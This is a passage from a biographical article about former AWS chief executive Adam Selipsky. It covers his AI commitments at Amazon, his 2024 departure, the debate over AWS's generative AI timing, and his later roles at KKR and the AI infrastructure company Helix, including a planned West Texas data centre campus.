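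Amazon's commitments went further than anything Selipsky said in the Associated Press interview. In its statement of support, Amazon listed a duty to report publicly what its AI systems can and cannot do, including their effects on fairness and bias. AWS later added a Bedrock feature called Guardrails, which customers can set to block harmful content or remove personal information. Amazon advertised that it could help them block up to 85% of harmful content. Guardrails is as much a product as a safety policy, because customers choose whether to use it.

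In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security appointed Selipsky to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. The other 21 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Under the department's founding notice, the board was to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on the use of AI in critical infrastructure and had no power to make rules. It planned to meet first in May and then every quarter. Selipsky stepped down as chief executive of AWS at the start of June, so he could have attended at most one of those meetings in that role.

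## Leaving Amazon, and the move to KKR and Helix, 2024 to 2026

Amazon announced on 14 May 2024 that Selipsky would step down, and Matt Garman took over as chief executive of AWS on 3 June. Garman had been a business-school intern at Amazon in the summer of 2005, the year Selipsky joined. He returned full-time in 2006 as one of the first AWS product managers and became the first one for EC2, which rents servers to customers. He led the team that built Elastic Block Store, which provides disk storage for those servers. He ran all of AWS's computing services from 2016 until 2020, when Jassy moved him to sales, marketing and support.

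### Why he left

In his message to staff that day, Jassy presented the departure as the end of the few years he and Selipsky had agreed on. The timing fits, since Selipsky had served three years and Garman had spent four learning the sales side. But when Jassy gave this account, he and Selipsky both had reason to make the change look planned. A loose understanding about "a few years" also doesn't explain why Selipsky left in 2024 rather than 2025 or 2026.

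Selipsky gave more personal reasons in his own message, where he said he wanted time with his family and "mental free space" to consider what to do next. During his last week, he told GeekWire that he had suspected he would want "one more meaningful leadership experience" outside Amazon. He thought AWS's renewed growth made it a sensible time to go, and said he deliberately had no plan. He did not run another company for two years, and then he took charge of a new one. His later career is consistent with these reasons and makes them more credible, but it does not prove them, because an executive whom Jassy had pushed out might have given the same ones.

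Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told CNBC that AWS was "caught flat-footed" by generative AI and suggested that Selipsky's exit was partly a result. Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon AWS CEO Adam Selipsky is out*, said AWS's troubles included several rounds of layoffs, a period of slower growth, and the impression that it was chasing its rivals in AI. Forrester analyst Lee Sustar thought the question of how to respond to Microsoft and Google "likely figured in Selipsky's exit", according to ITPro's *Sluggish growth and blindsided by generative AI*. His colleague Tracy Woo called the departure unsurprising after the slowdown, but pointed out that growth had slowed at all the big cloud providers.

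None of these analysts claimed to know what Jassy and Selipsky had discussed. Poor results are an unlikely reason for a dismissal in May 2024, because growth had just recovered to 17% and profit had risen even faster. Worry about AI is more plausible, since a company can grow quickly and still fear missing the next large market. The simplest explanation is that Selipsky left under the agreed term, though dissatisfaction over AI may have affected the timing.

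### Whether AWS was late to generative AI

AWS was slower than Microsoft to bring generative AI products to market. Bedrock opened to all customers ten months after ChatGPT appeared. GeekWire noted that the technology news site The Information had reported in 2023 on an earlier delay to Bedrock and on AI investments that Amazon had missed. In July 2023, two months before Bedrock's general release, AWS vice president Swami Sivasubramanian said it had drawn "thousands of customers", so any delay kept willing customers waiting.

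Sustar argued that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had given it the initiative, both in new AI services and in adding AI to its existing products. He thought AWS had to decide whether to follow Microsoft into finished applications or keep supplying components for customers to build their own. Selipsky had begun to do both, with Bedrock as a component and the assistant Amazon Q as an application.

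Market share is an imperfect measure of how AWS fared in generative AI. Synergy Research Group estimates that Microsoft gained five percentage points of the cloud market between late 2021 and early 2024, while AWS lost two. But those figures cover all spending on cloud infrastructure, most of which was unrelated to generative AI, and almost half of the period came before ChatGPT's release.

In his exit interview with GeekWire, Selipsky rejected the charge that AWS was late. He said that story had "much more sizzle" than the actual history, and that Amazon had worked on AI for many years before ChatGPT. This did not address the criticism, which was about generative AI rather than older kinds. His better argument was that companies get more from a model when it can use their own data, and AWS had spent years helping customers move their data into its cloud. He thought no competitor could easily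 copy that advantage, though he said success in AI was "not our birthright".

A year after the handover, AWS was growing at about the same pace as when he left. Its revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $30.9 billion, a run rate of $124 billion, according to CRN's *Former AWS CEO Selipsky Joins KKR To Build Top 'AI Infrastructure Investor'*. That was 24% more than in the first quarter of 2024, or roughly 18% a year. Growth would probably have slowed if a late start in AI had driven away many customers.

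Such results are harder to use for judging particular decisions from before June 2024. AWS's leaders expected generative AI to bring in "multiple billions" of dollars in 2024, Del Rey reported, which would have been only a few per cent of AWS's total revenue. AWS could therefore have fallen well behind in AI and still grown on storage and ordinary computing. Revenue after June 2024 also reflects both men's decisions. Selipsky announced the agreement under which Anthropic trains its models on AWS, but Garman decided what to build and sell afterwards. And no revenue figure can show how much more AWS would have earned if it had started earlier. Comparing AI revenue at AWS and Microsoft from 2023 onwards would be a better test.

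Amazon has since made some OpenAI models available to eligible customers through Bedrock. That fits Selipsky's argument that customers would want a choice of models, but the lack of OpenAI's models was the largest gap in the choice he could offer.

### Adviser to KKR

In September 2025, 15 months after leaving AWS, Selipsky became senior technology and AI strategy adviser to KKR, an investment firm. He was to advise its $179 billion real assets business, which includes its infrastructure investments, on strategy, governance and where to invest. By then, KKR had committed about $42 billion to digital infrastructure and owned stakes in five data centre companies with more than 155 sites in total.

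Selipsky praised KKR for "integrating power, data centers, and connectivity" and said he wanted to help make it the world's leading investor in AI infrastructure. The idea behind Helix was already in place at KKR when he arrived. The firm had started a project in Bosque County, Texas, that put a data centre next to its power supply, and Waldemar Szlezak, KKR's head of digital infrastructure, was describing a plan to unite its data centre and energy investments.

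Selipsky was also a director of Circle Internet, a digital currency company. According to KKR's biography of him, he had been a member of the US government's AI safety board.

### Helix and its backers

Bloomberg's *KKR Preparing New $10 Billion AI Firm Led by Ex-Amazon Web Chief* (2026) was the first to report, on 30 April and citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, that KKR had secured more than $10 billion for a company that would design, build, own and run AI infrastructure. KKR launched the company, Helix Digital Infrastructure, on 11 June 2026, with Selipsky as co-founder and chief executive and Szlezak as chief investment officer.

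Helix aims to serve hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as AWS, Microsoft and Google. A hyperscaler that needs a new site normally has to arrange land and buildings, a power supply and fibre-optic connections with different companies. Helix proposes to finance and coordinate all of these. KKR's launch announcement, republished by the trade site I-Connect007, lists data centres, power plants, transmission lines and fibre networks among the assets Helix may own.

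The other founding investors were the Kuwait Investment Authority (Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund), the chipmaker Nvidia, and the US electricity company Vistra. In September six Samsung companies agreed to invest another $1 billion, half of it from Samsung Electronics, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Group to invest $1 bil. in AI infrastructure company Helix* (2026). KKR did not break down the original $10 billion by investor, but Vistra has disclosed its own commitment.

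| Investor | Disclosed commitment | What else it brings |
|---|---|---|
| KKR | Not broken out | Experience of owning data centres, power plants and fibre networks |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Not broken out | Long-term capital only |
| Nvidia | Not broken out | DSX, its blueprint for data centres built around its chips |
| Vistra | Up to $1 billion | Electricity from existing power plants, and experience of building new ones |
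| Samsung companies | $1 billion | Possible links with their technology and other businesses |

Nvidia and Vistra can profit from Helix twice, as owners and as suppliers. That gives them a reason to help it succeed, but it may make it harder for Helix to choose a competitor's chips or electricity when those are cheaper. At AWS, Selipsky had promoted Amazon's Trainium chips as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. The launch announcement doesn't limit Helix to Nvidia's designs, and hyperscalers with their own chips would probably object to such a limit.

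Helix's $10 billion is a modest sum in this industry. BNN Bloomberg's *KKR launches US$10 billion AI infrastructure company with Nvidia, Vistra* (2026) reported that in the same week, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone said they would finance a $35 billion expansion of computing capacity for Anthropic. Helix can borrow to build more. If, hypothetically, lenders put up $3 for every $1 from investors, $10 billion would pay for $40 billion of construction.

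Around the start of September, Helix made its first two senior hires under Selipsky, according to a single unnamed source in The Information's *The Two New Executives Steering KKR's $10 Billion AI Infrastructure Bet*. One was Jonathan Lin, a former executive of the data centre company Equinix, and the other was apparently Kleber Costa, from the power company AES.

### The argument for building everything together

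Selipsky argues for Helix on the grounds that the industry has built data centres, power and network connections "on separate tracks". He said in CRN's *AWS' Former CEO Launches New AI Infrastructure Startup Helix Digital* that this fragmentation had become a bottleneck and was slowing the benefits of AI for businesses, governments and citizens. He added that he had seen at AWS what happens when demand for computing outruns the physical infrastructure.

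Suppose a building takes 18 months, a fibre line 12 and a grid connection 42. If three companies start on the same day, the finished building is unusable for two years. A developer in charge of the whole project would see this delay at the outset and might install its own generators in 24 months, so the site could open a year and a half earlier.

In this invented example, though, the time saved comes from the generators. Coordination helps a developer notice the slowest part and plan around it, but it does not produce more turbines or a faster grid connection. BNN Bloomberg reported shortages of power and electronic components, and Helix has to compete for both. Its real advantage may be Vistra, whose chief executive, Jim Burke, said Helix could use electricity from existing plants while Vistra developed new ones. Vistra had already agreed to supply hyperscalers with more than 5,000 megawatts.

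An anonymous executive at an AWS partner company told CRN that Helix would take time to get going but might win customers faster than most start-ups because of Selipsky's reputation. The executive gave no evidence beyond Selipsky's contacts and experience. Hyperscalers already know how to build data centres, so Helix has to offer them money, sites or electricity that they cannot get as quickly themselves.

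### A project in West Texas

Helix's first publicly reported project appears to be a campus near Midland, in the Texas oilfields. Vistra (2026) announced it on 2 December with Helix and Diamondback Energy, an oil and gas producer. The first stage would supply 486 megawatts, about as much electricity as 400,000 American homes use on average. The customer is an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab", according to EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026). KKR created Helix to serve hyperscalers, but its first customer may be a lab that doesn't belong to one.

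Diamondback is providing about 2,000 acres and the natural gas. Vistra will run the power supply under a 15-year contract, and Helix brings capital and data centre experience. The partners expect service to begin in the last quarter of 2027 and reach full power by mid-2028. A grid connection of up to 800 megawatts could follow in 2029 at the earliest. On-site generation would therefore let the lab start at least a year before the grid could serve it, the kind of time saving Selipsky had promised.

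The cost is uncertain. Focal News' *Vistra, Diamondback and KKR's Helix Plan $2.3B Gas-Fired AI Data Center Campus* (2026) put it at $2.3 billion, but EconoTimes reported that the partners had disclosed no figure. That is $4.7 million a megawatt, which might pay for the power supply but could hardly cover the AI chips too, usually the most expensive part of such a site. A day later, *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) reported that the Houston company ERock had agreed to supply generators for a Texas campus of exactly this size, so it is probably the same one.

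### Opposition to data centres

Helix began work as many communities were trying to stop data centres, and The Real Deal's *Billions flow across data center deals despite headwinds* (2026) reported its launch alongside local moratoriums on new sites. In his launch statements, Selipsky discussed delays for customers but not this opposition.

Part of the dispute in Texas is about on-site gas generators, which Helix plans to use at Midland. They reduce demand on the public grid but pollute the air nearby. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reported in July that state regulators were letting AI data centres start up hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review. By November, data centres in Texas had permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas power, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's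 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (2026). Midland's first stage equals about 2% of that.

The Midland partners have partly addressed a common complaint about water. They expect nearly all of the project's water to be recycled or to come from what they call sustainable sources. The location may also help, because a large ranch in an oilfield has fewer neighbours to object than a site on the edge of a town.

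Vistra has supported a pause on data centres in Texas. *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026) quotes Burke telling investors in August that he would "like to see the queues culled". If Burke meant the queue for grid connections, this need not conflict with Vistra's investment in Helix, because removing speculative projects would help serious developers, including Helix.

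A broader pause would be a greater risk. Texas resumed approving permits for data centre gas plants in November after a two-month pause, Thomas reported, but governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned on pausing all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. If Hinojosa imposes that pause before the Midland campus has every permit it needs, the partners could miss their target of opening in late 2027.
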